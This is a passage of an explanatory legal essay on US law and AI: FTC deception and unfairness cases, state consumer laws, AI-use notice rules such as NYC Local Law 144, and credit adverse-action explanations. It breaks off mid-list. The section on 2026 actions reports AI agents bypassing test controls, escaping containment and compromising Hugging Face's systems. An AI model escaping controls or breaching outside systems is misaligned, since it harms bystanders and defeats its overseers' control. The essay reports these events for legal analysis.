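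A year later, on December 22, 2025, the FTC set the Rytr order aside. By then it had only two members, Ferguson and another Republican, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). In its AI Action Plan, the White House had told the agency to review its old orders and seek changes to any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the first result of that review.

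The reasoning matters for anyone who makes a general-purpose tool. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which a supplier may be liable for deception by its customers:

- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they then use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break Section 5.

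The commissioners found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these. Rytr had not written deceptive marketing itself, and an honest customer could use its tool for a first draft. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or that anyone had published the reviews. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint did not show a likely injury to consumers. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the original theory would apply equally to the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

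That comparison is only partly convincing, because a pencil maker cannot see what its customers write, while Rytr kept records. Someone who generates thousands of reviews has probably not tried thousands of products, so a future commission could argue that such records give a company reason to know the reviews are fake. The 2025 order leaves room for this argument. In it, the commission faulted the complaint for failing to connect the records to Rytr's knowledge, but did not rule out that records could prove such knowledge.

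Under the FTC's current view, a toolmaker is not liable merely because its product could be misused, but it can be liable if it knows of actual misuse. Suppose a company sells voice-cloning software to audiobook publishers, and a stranger uses it to impersonate a bank. The company is probably not liable. But if the bank reports the account and the company keeps serving it, the company could be liable because it has reason to know what its customer is doing.

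Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) suggests that the FTC is shifting its focus from the tool to the people who publish fake reviews. The FTC also sent companies a letter about its 2024 rule against such reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it alleges unfairness. Neither change is permanent, because the commission, not a court, made the decision.

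### The state versions

Every state has its own law against unfair or deceptive business conduct. Many copy the wording of Section 5, but state courts don't always apply the federal tests. Sawchak (2012) criticized North Carolina's courts for judging unfairness by a list of adjectives instead of asking whether the injured person could reasonably have avoided the harm. He argued that this made outcomes unpredictable and that the courts should adopt the federal condition. A company that sells an AI product nationwide may therefore pass the federal test and still lose in a state court.

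Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, but many state laws give consumers a private right of action. California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, lets private plaintiffs sue if they have lost money or property because of the practice. Its ban on "unlawful" practices also lets plaintiffs base a case on a company's violation of another law.

### Actions against frontier developers in 2026

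In the fall of 2026, federal and state officials used these old laws against frontier developers after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during testing.

On October 14, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards (Curi, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, part of a probe that began in the summer (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies, whom it did not name, had received such demands too (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs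 testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

The FTC has made these demands without publicly saying that either company broke the law. Investigators could check for deception by comparing the companies' marketing with what they actually did, and for unfairness by using the records on safeguards to assess whether weak precautions were likely to injure consumers.

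The states have gone further. Also on October 14, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI deceived people, especially parents, by claiming without basis that its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. Iowa added a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts may now consider much the same claims. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

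On November 16, California sued OpenAI over its testing of AI models, under the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

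OpenAI has acknowledged that its experimental models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. California still has to prove that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI's statements about safety were misleading. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

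The case also shows a limit of consumer law, because Hugging Face was a bystander, not a customer that had relied on OpenAI's promises. OpenAI says that the incident did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so it could argue that customers had no reason to care about internal tests. The nuisance claim avoids this problem because it concerns interference with rights that a whole community shares. States have brought such claims against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results.

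Four days before California sued, four nonprofits brought their own case under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants. Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits will have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

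### How far the ban can replace a law on AI

The FTC usually acts after harm has occurred. Rite Aid, for example, had stopped using facial recognition more than three years before the agency sued. The FTC can act earlier, because the unfairness test covers practices "likely" to cause injury and a deception case requires no injury. But companies do not have to submit products to the FTC before selling them, while the makers of many medical devices must submit theirs to the FDA.

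An FTC order binds only the company it names, so another pharmacy chain could install the same cameras and software as Rite Aid and would have to work out for itself how much testing was enough.

Another weakness is the FTC's limited power to make companies pay. It generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek penalties, now more than $50,000 per violation, if the company breaks an existing order or knowingly breaks certain rules, such as the one on fake reviews. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's main method of winning refunds for consumers directly in federal court, though slower routes to refunds remain.

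California can seek penalties for a first violation, here $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI defendants. The total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the maximum would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If a misleading statement counted once for each of a million users, the maximum would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order requiring OpenAI to change its testing could matter more than either penalty.

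The Rytr case shows that the FTC's priorities change with its majority, since the law was the same in December 2025 as in December 2024. The president has also asked the FTC to explain when Section 5 overrides state AI laws, which would turn a consumer protection statute into a limit on the states. Still, the FTC under Ferguson has continued to scrutinize AI companies. It set aside the Rytr order but cited the DoNotPay case as the kind of enforcement it would continue, and ten months later it was demanding documents from two of the largest developers.

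Defenders of this approach can point out that the ban is already in force and covers products that Congress has never considered. California sued OpenAI about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, without needing a new law. The ban's brief wording applied to both a pharmacy's cameras and a robot lawyer, and a detailed statute could have missed one of them.

A case that is filed quickly may still be decided slowly, however, and settlements like Rite Aid's leave few precedents. Engineers also can't learn from a word as general as "unfair" how to isolate a dangerous model during a test. A judge in the OpenAI case may have to decide what safeguards are adequate with little case law, though statutes that require safety frameworks could supply part of the standard.

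## Notice that an AI system is being used

People can rarely use these laws if they do not know that software was involved. Rite Aid's customers did not know about the facial recognition, and many job applicants do not know about the hiring software used on them. A growing number of laws therefore require notice, which means telling people that a company or agency is using an automated system on them, or that they are talking to one. Notice does not include the reasons for a particular decision. A bank that writes "we use AI to assess applications" has given notice, but a rejected applicant still does not know why the bank refused the loan.

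### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published in 2022 by the Biden White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, is the best-known American call for such notice. It sets out five principles for automated systems. The fourth, "Notice and Explanation", begins "You should know that an automated system is being used". It covers any system, whether run by a company or a government, that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, even if the system is only one factor in a decision.

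Under this principle, people should be notified of a system before it affects them, or at least while it does. The notice should be in plain language and name the organization that designed the system and the one using it. The organization using the system should update the notice when the system's use or main functions change, and should test whether people can find it, read it quickly and act on it.

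The White House illustrated the principle with four cases, all of which involved public services or the police:

- A state cut off an older disabled client's home care under Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. The client's lawyer could not find out why until a witness mentioned in court that the state had adopted a new algorithm.
- Officials opened a child welfare investigation of a parent because of an algorithm's risk score. Nobody had told the parent that the agency was collecting data for such a score.
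- A predictive policing system put people on a watch list for gun violence without any explanation.
- A benefits system changed its criteria without telling anyone, and data entry errors led it to deny people benefits. The errors came to light only after someone demanded an explanation of the system.

The Blueprint is not binding. The office described it as a white paper that is not US government policy and creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. The office also made exceptions for law enforcement, where notice "may not be appropriate" if it would reveal sources or methods, and for national security and defense agencies, which follow their own policies. The police watch list could fall under the law enforcement exception, so even a binding version of the Blueprint might not have helped the people on it.

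### Four kinds of notice

Laws on notice differ in who receives it and when.

| Kind | Who receives it | Example | What the recipient might do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public posting | Anyone who looks for it | A summary of a bias audit on an employer's website | Compare employers, investigate, complain |
| Notice before a decision | The person whom the system will assess | A statement in a job advertisement that software will rank applicants | Ask for an accommodation, or apply elsewhere |
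| Label | The person talking to a chatbot or looking at AI-generated content | A chatbot's opening message that it is not human | Ask for a person, or check the information |
| Notice to the government | A public agency | An employer's report that AI contributed to layoffs | Collect statistics, open an inquiry |

Governments also post public notices. New York City publishes a yearly list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use, although Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) says the list depends on agencies to report their own tools. New rules in Colorado and California will require notices before certain decisions. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer users a visible label.

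Evidence about one kind of notice may not apply to another. People might ignore a long document on a company's website but still read a single line at the top of a chat window.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has applied since July 2023 to employers that use certain software to screen applicants or choose employees for promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out their main duties. Each year, an independent auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website. It must also tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool, which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses, and how to request another selection process or an accommodation.

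Local Law 144 sets no limit on how large a disparity may be. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool strongly favors men and still comply, though it might then face a lawsuit under Title VII.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgment. Under the city's regulations, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. Suppose two firms buy the same software to score interviews. One firm bases 40% of its decision on the score, 30% on a work sample and 30% on references, so the law applies. The other gives the work sample 40% and the score 30%, so it does not have to audit the tool or tell anyone about it. Applicants cannot see these weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

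*Null Compliance* (2024) examined what a job seeker could find a few months after the law took effect. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In all, they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

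These low numbers do not show that most employers broke the law. Some may have used no such software, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email to applicants. The researchers used the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no notice and cannot tell whether the employer owed one. Their sample also leaned toward professional jobs, because most of the employers in it had hired Cornell graduates.

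The published audits are weak evidence about hiring software in general. Only nine of their 386 comparisons between groups fell below the four-fifths rule of thumb, but employers have good reason to withhold bad results, since a published disparity could help someone sue them. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market fail the four-fifths test, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

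The city has done little to find out which employers are hiding something. DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring software went to the wrong place. Officials also had not consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

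The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It may also have become more willing to act. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. That sum would matter to a small employer, but a large one might rather pay it than publish evidence that could be used against it in a discrimination suit.

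New York City's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Illinois and the problem of scope

Since January 1, 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has required employers to give notice when they use AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other employment decisions. Unlike New York City's narrower rule, this duty applies regardless of how much weight the employer gives the AI. The act does not require an audit. It separately bans discriminatory uses of AI, including the use of zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait.

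The statute is short, and it leaves important questions open. Byte Back's *Illinois passes bill to regulate use of artificial intelligence in employment settings* (2024) points out that the notice clause mentions only an "employee", even though it covers recruitment and hiring. The Illinois Department of Human Rights proposed rules in May 2026 that would have extended notice to prospective employees. According to Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026), each notice would have included:

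- the tool's product name, developer and vendor
- the decision it influences
- its purpose and the kinds of data it collects
- the types of job for which the employer uses it
- a contact for questions
- the right to request a reasonable accommodation

Employers would have had to give this notice whenever AI "influences or facilitates" a covered decision. If a manager asked a chatbot to tidy up interview notes before choosing between two candidates, the employer might have had to notify both. NFIB, an association of small businesses, had objected to an earlier draft as an unreasonable burden (NFIB).

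The department withdrew the proposal on June 2, saying it needed to work with other state agencies, and gave no new timetable. Employers must still give notice, but there are no official rules on its timing or content.

Illinois also gives workers a stronger remedy. New York City's law depends on the city to act, whereas workers in Illinois can file a charge with the state or sue under the Human Rights Act (SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*). JD Supra's *Illinois Adopts AI-in-Employment Regulations* lists damages and attorneys' fees among the possible consequences for employers. But a worker who wasn't notified still has to discover that the employer used AI, and the notice would have been the main way to find out.

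New York City defines the tools its law covers narrowly and Illinois defines them broadly, and both choices have drawbacks. A narrow definition lets employers arrange their procedures to avoid the law. Under a broad one, nearly every employer may post the same sentence about using AI, and applicants would learn little about the tools that could keep them from being hired.

### Chatbots in Utah and New York City

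Utah adopted rules for chatbots early. Its Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024, and the legislature narrowed it a year later. A business that uses generative AI to deal with consumers must now disclose this if someone clearly asks whether they are talking to a human. People in licensed professions, such as medicine, must disclose it at the start, but only in high-risk conversations, for example if the AI collects health information and gives advice that a patient might rely on for a major decision. A business that discloses its AI at the start and throughout the conversation is protected from enforcement of these rules.

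Utah's general rule protects only people who suspect they are dealing with AI and clearly ask. Typing "Is anyone there?" is probably not clear enough. The rules are stricter for chatbots that offer mental health support. Their suppliers must disclose that the chatbot is not human before a person first uses it, when the person returns after a week without using it, and whenever the person asks.

New York City proposed a more demanding rule on October 20, 2026. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not clearly tell consumers at the start that they were dealing with an automated system. The rule would cover phone menus as well as AI chatbots.

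The city would require more than disclosure. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to let customers talk to a person instead and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". They could not keep sending people back to menus that do not answer their questions. Gold (2026) explains in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* that if the chatbot could not do what a customer asked, the business would have to connect the customer to a human quickly. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November.

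### Connecticut's disclosure of AI-related layoffs

*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) cites Connecticut's 2026 act, SB 5, alongside the Illinois and New York City laws. Under the act, employers that report mass layoffs must also disclose to the state whether the layoffs are related to AI. New York State has asked a similar question on its layoff form since March 2025, and a bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require the state's public reports on mass layoffs to include whether AI was a substantial cause.

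Such a notice is supposed to give officials figures on how AI affects jobs, but it does not help a worker contest a dismissal. The figures will depend on how employers describe their own motives. If a company buys an AI system for customer service, loses a large client and then dismisses 200 people, it could honestly name either event as the cause. It may also prefer to call the layoffs a restructuring to avoid bad publicity. A company that responds to AI by hiring fewer people will have no layoffs to report.

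### Whether people see and understand notices

A notice can protect people only if they see it, understand it, have an alternative and are able to act. Notices under Local Law 144 are hard to find. When the students in *Null Compliance* searched employers' websites, they clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Employers had put the documents in footers, drop-down menus and FAQs. The students were trained and were looking for these documents, so ordinary applicants would probably find even fewer. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the same study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the notices.

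Research on privacy policies suggests that making documents easier to find would not be enough. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that should have taken around half an hour to read. Nearly all the students missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their firstborn child as payment. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen observed real shoppers and found that only one or two in every 1,000 visitors to software sellers' websites opened the license agreement.

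Skipping these documents is reasonable. *Null Compliance* cites an earlier estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take hundreds of hours a year. A notice of one or two sentences takes much less time to read, and a job applicant might read it more carefully because someone looking for work has more at stake than a student signing up for a social network.

Published audits can also be hard to understand. The researchers judged that none of them explained enough to help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Most were tables of selection rates with little commentary. Some employers added to the confusion by posting an audit along with a statement that the law did not apply to their tool. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audits actually were. The rest included privacy notices and diversity reports.

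A chatbot label avoids most of these difficulties, because it is short and appears where the person is already looking.

### Whether people have an alternative

In New York City, an applicant who reads and understands a notice may still have no good choice. The employer must explain how to request a different selection process, but it does not have to grant the request unless another law requires it to, as disability law sometimes does. If the employer refuses, the applicant can accept the software or look for another job. Looking elsewhere may be tolerable if few employers use the tool, but it is a poor option for someone like Derek Mobley, who says he encountered Workday's software at one employer after another.

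Even a real alternative can be hard to judge. No law makes employers publish how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant who avoids an imperfect program might get a worse recruiter. Under the Blueprint's separate principle on human alternatives, people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and reach a person who can fix mistakes. New York City's chatbot proposal would likewise combine notice with a right to a human, while Local Law 144 requires notice without guaranteeing an alternative.

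Applicants also find it hard to act after a decision, because a rejected applicant who knows that an employer used AI still does not know whether the AI caused the rejection. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaints to the city under Local Law 144.

Critics could conclude that notice mainly protects companies, which can say that the applicant knew about the software and applied anyway. That defense would not help much against a discrimination claim, because an employer cannot avoid liability under Title VII by warning applicants that its test is biased. It may help more in consumer law, where a clear disclosure can defeat a claim of deception.

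### How disclosure changes trust and behavior

Labels that people do notice can have large effects, though not always useful ones. Luo and colleagues, in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), ran a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from either a human or a chatbot. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as skilled workers. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew it was a chatbot thought it was less knowledgeable and cared less about them, although it was just as competent. People now have far more experience with AI, so the effect may be smaller today.

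*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments set in offices, classrooms and investment funds. In all of them, people had less trust in a person or organization that disclosed using AI. The effect persisted when the disclosure was reworded or made compulsory. Trust fell even further, however, if someone else exposed the use of AI.

These results help explain why companies rarely volunteer that they use AI. A business that discloses it could lose customers to a competitor that stays silent. A legal duty to disclose removes that advantage if the government enforces it. The results also weaken the claim that notice is harmless, since a patient who distrusts an accurate diagnosis because of a label may be worse off. Whether losing trust helps or harms people depends on whether the system deserved it, and a bare notice does not give them enough information to judge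 that.

Labels appear to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an AI wrote the messages, some were told that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far their views moved. This is discouraging for lawmakers who want labels to protect voters from AI-written propaganda. Labels can still let readers know who wrote the text, which some people value for its own sake.

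### Readers other than consumers

There is evidence that consumers ignore notices, but defenders reasonably reply that a notice can work even if almost no consumer reads it, as long as a journalist, a regulator or a lawyer does. Few shoppers read a company's financial statements either, but the company knows that analysts do.

New York City's experience partly supports this. Because employers had to post audits, researchers could check them and had collected 116 by November 2024. The Comptroller's staff could also recheck 32 companies and show how much the city had missed. *Null Compliance* reports that at least one employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York City in order to comply, while still using them elsewhere. That employer changed its behavior without any applicant having to read a notice, although nobody knows whether its hiring became fairer.

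In one of the Blueprint's cases, a client's lawyer had to learn about a state's Medicaid algorithm from a witness because the state had not published a notice. In another case, involving benefits, the errors surfaced only because someone demanded an explanation.

Consumers need a short notice at the right moment, while researchers need complete records in one place. New York City has no central collection of audits, so anyone studying them must search employers' websites one at a time, and employers can take an audit down. Before the *Null Compliance* study began, one employer took down an audit that showed ratios below four-fifths for two groups.

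Outsiders also need to know what a missing notice means. The city could require every large employer to file a short statement each year saying whether it uses automated tools in hiring, including any it believes fall outside the law. An employer that didn't file would clearly be breaking the rule, and an investigator could check a "no" against vendors' customer lists. Employers would have some extra paperwork, and officials would still have to verify the answers.

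## Explanation of an automated decision

A borrower who learns that a bank used software on their application will usually want to know why it refused them. Engineers and lawmakers call the answer an explanation, but they use that word for three different things:

- A general account describes how a system works for everyone, including what data it uses and what it predicts.
- Reasons identify what led to one particular result for one particular person.
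- Recourse tells the person what they could change to get a different result.

A company can give one kind of explanation without the others. A lender could publish every detail of its scoring system and still leave an applicant unsure which part of their record led to the denial. It could also tell the applicant "Your debts are too high" without saying how much debt it would accept.

| Law or policy | General account | Reasons | Recourse |
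|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | No | Yes, for credit decisions | No |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | No | Only for a credit score, not for the decision | Partly, through a right to see a report and dispute errors |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Partly, since employers must name the traits a tool assesses | No | No |
| FDA conditions for decision-support software | Yes, for the doctor | Yes, for the doctor | No |
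| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if that is the explanation's purpose |

Few laws require recourse. Minnesota's privacy law comes closest because it lets people ask what they could have done to get a different result. Colorado's new disclosure rules cover automated decisions well beyond lending.

### Adverse action notices

In 1976, Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act to require lenders to explain why they refuse credit. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) summarizes Congress's reasons. Lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they knew they had to explain their decisions, and applicants could learn how to improve their credit or correct a mistake in the lender's information. Congress also hoped that the requirement would increase competition among lenders.

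The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. An adverse action includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send a notice of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them within 60 days. The lender must state the principal reasons, meaning the few factors that most affected the decision. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

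The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, although the agency doubts that listing more than four would help. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. For example, it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary also gives the example "age of automobile". An applicant given that reason could learn that their car's age hurt their application without learning whether the car was too old or too new.

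The commentary also covers the many lenders that combine software with human judgment. If an applicant fails the automated score, the reasons given must come from the score. If the applicant passes but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If a borderline score sends the file to an officer who refuses it, the reasons must come from both.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers more kinds of decisions but requires less explanation. It applies to anyone who takes an adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit history or a tenant screening report. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, a landlord who rejects a tenant because of such a report must name the company that supplied it and state that the company did not make the decision and cannot explain it. The landlord must also tell the tenant about the rights to a free copy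 of the report and to dispute errors in it. If the landlord used a credit score, the notice must include the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four.

The act also does not require the landlord to give reasons for the decision, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026), which advocates for low-income consumers. If the landlord's software uses only the application form and the landlord's own records, the act requires no notice. NCLC adds that many courts have read 2003 amendments as preventing consumers from suing over missing notices.

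A lender that uses a credit report usually has to comply with both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and it cannot list the factors behind a credit score in place of the reasons for a refusal. For example, someone with a good score, lowered slightly by an old late payment, might be refused because their income is too small for the loan. The lender would have to give the applicant's income as the reason, not the late payment.

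### The CFPB's circulars on complex algorithms

These rules date from a time when lenders mostly used points tables, in which each factor adds a set number of points. The CFPB has several times changed what it emphasizes about how the rules apply to newer models. In its 2020 *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, the CFPB stressed the latitude lenders had in wording their reasons, and expected tools for explaining complex models to improve.

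The CFPB was stricter in its circular of May 2022. It wrote that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions, and that not understanding its own methods is no defense. In a footnote, it warned that techniques for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check those approximations, which may be impossible for some systems. The circular did not name any forbidden model, but this reasoning would rule out any model whose results a lender could not reliably explain.

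In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to tick the closest box on its sample notice if it was not the real reason for a decision. The boxes cover common reasons, such as an incomplete application or too few credit references. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history".

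This second example was based on a real case, in which the FTC alleged in 2008 that CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit because of purchases at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023), an article by lawyers in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, nevertheless accused the CFPB of "overt suspicion" toward AI.

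Neither circular is in force now. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day (NCLC, 2025). NCLC later noted that the CFPB had not rejected the circulars' reasoning. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* reports that the agency said it might reissue some of the withdrawn documents.

Lenders' duty to give accurate and specific reasons never depended on the circulars, and the commentary on the sample forms separately forbids ticking the closest listed reason when it isn't the actual one. The withdrawal of the circulars matters most for borderline wording. If a lender refuses someone because of their profession and writes "insufficient projected income", there is no longer a published statement that this is probably illegal, although a court could still decide that it is.

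*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column in the mortgage trade press, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of May 5, 2026 with much the same content as Circular 2022-03. Liput may have confused the two numbers, since NCLC's letter to Congress three months later discusses only the withdrawn circulars.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in a final rule of April 22, 2026. It removed disparate impact from the regulation, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and restricted special lending programs for disadvantaged groups, which the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists as the main changes. None of these changes alters the duty to give reasons. The rule took effect on July 21, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The National Urban League and an association of community developers sued over the three changes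 on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

They do reduce what a borrower can do with those reasons. Suppose many women receive notices citing short employment because they took time off to raise children. Under the old rule, they could have argued that the factor had an unjustified disparate impact. The CFPB now says the act does not allow such a claim. A separate rule of May 1 also dropped the requirement that lenders report why they deny small-business loans, which will make patterns across refusals harder to find.

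### A refusal with two main reasons

A lender's refusal can have more than one explanation, even when the lender uses a simple points table. Suppose a lender scores three factors: how long applicants have held their job, how much of their available credit they have used, and how many lenders have recently checked their credit report. Applicants need at least 150 points to pass, and one who scores 120 is refused.

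| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment length | 30 | 40 | 10 | 55 | 25 |
| Debt use | 50 | 70 | 20 | 55 | 5 |
| Recent inquiries | 40 | 45 | 5 | 42 | 2 |
| Total | 120 | 155 | 35 | 152 | 32 |

This applicant lost the most points on debt use when compared with all applicants, but on employment length when compared with people who barely passed. People just above the pass mark tended to make up for middling debt scores with many years in one job, which this applicant lacks.

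The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or slightly above the pass mark. The lender may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either one. It does not have to tell the applicant which method it chose.

So the main reason in this case depends on the comparison chosen. One method compares the applicant with a typical applicant, and the other with someone who narrowly succeeded. Both answers are accurate, but they would lead the applicant to act differently. An applicant who sees "debt use" might pay off a credit card, while one who sees "employment length" might put off changing jobs.

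If a lender considers 30 factors but has room to list only four, the method used to select those four can determine whether the applicant hears about a factor at all. A lender that considers only three factors could avoid this problem by listing them all. Lenders also have some freedom to pick the method with the least embarrassing results. A regulator could reduce that freedom by requiring each lender to choose one method in advance and apply it to every applicant.

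Addressing the main reason for a denial may not be enough to get approved, either. This applicant has 120 points and needs 150. Matching the average debt use of all applicants would add 20 points, for a total of 140. Matching the average employment length of those who just passed would add 25, for a total of 145, so neither change alone would be enough.

### Shapley values and counterfactuals

In a points table, the points for one factor don't depend on the other factors, but in a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others. A short time in a job might matter little for an applicant without debts and a lot for one with large debts, so a lender cannot determine the effect of either factor by itself.

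Shapley values are a common way to divide the result among the factors. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the gains of a group among its members, and Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). The calculation works like this:

1. Choose a reference applicant, such as an average one, and note the model's score for them.
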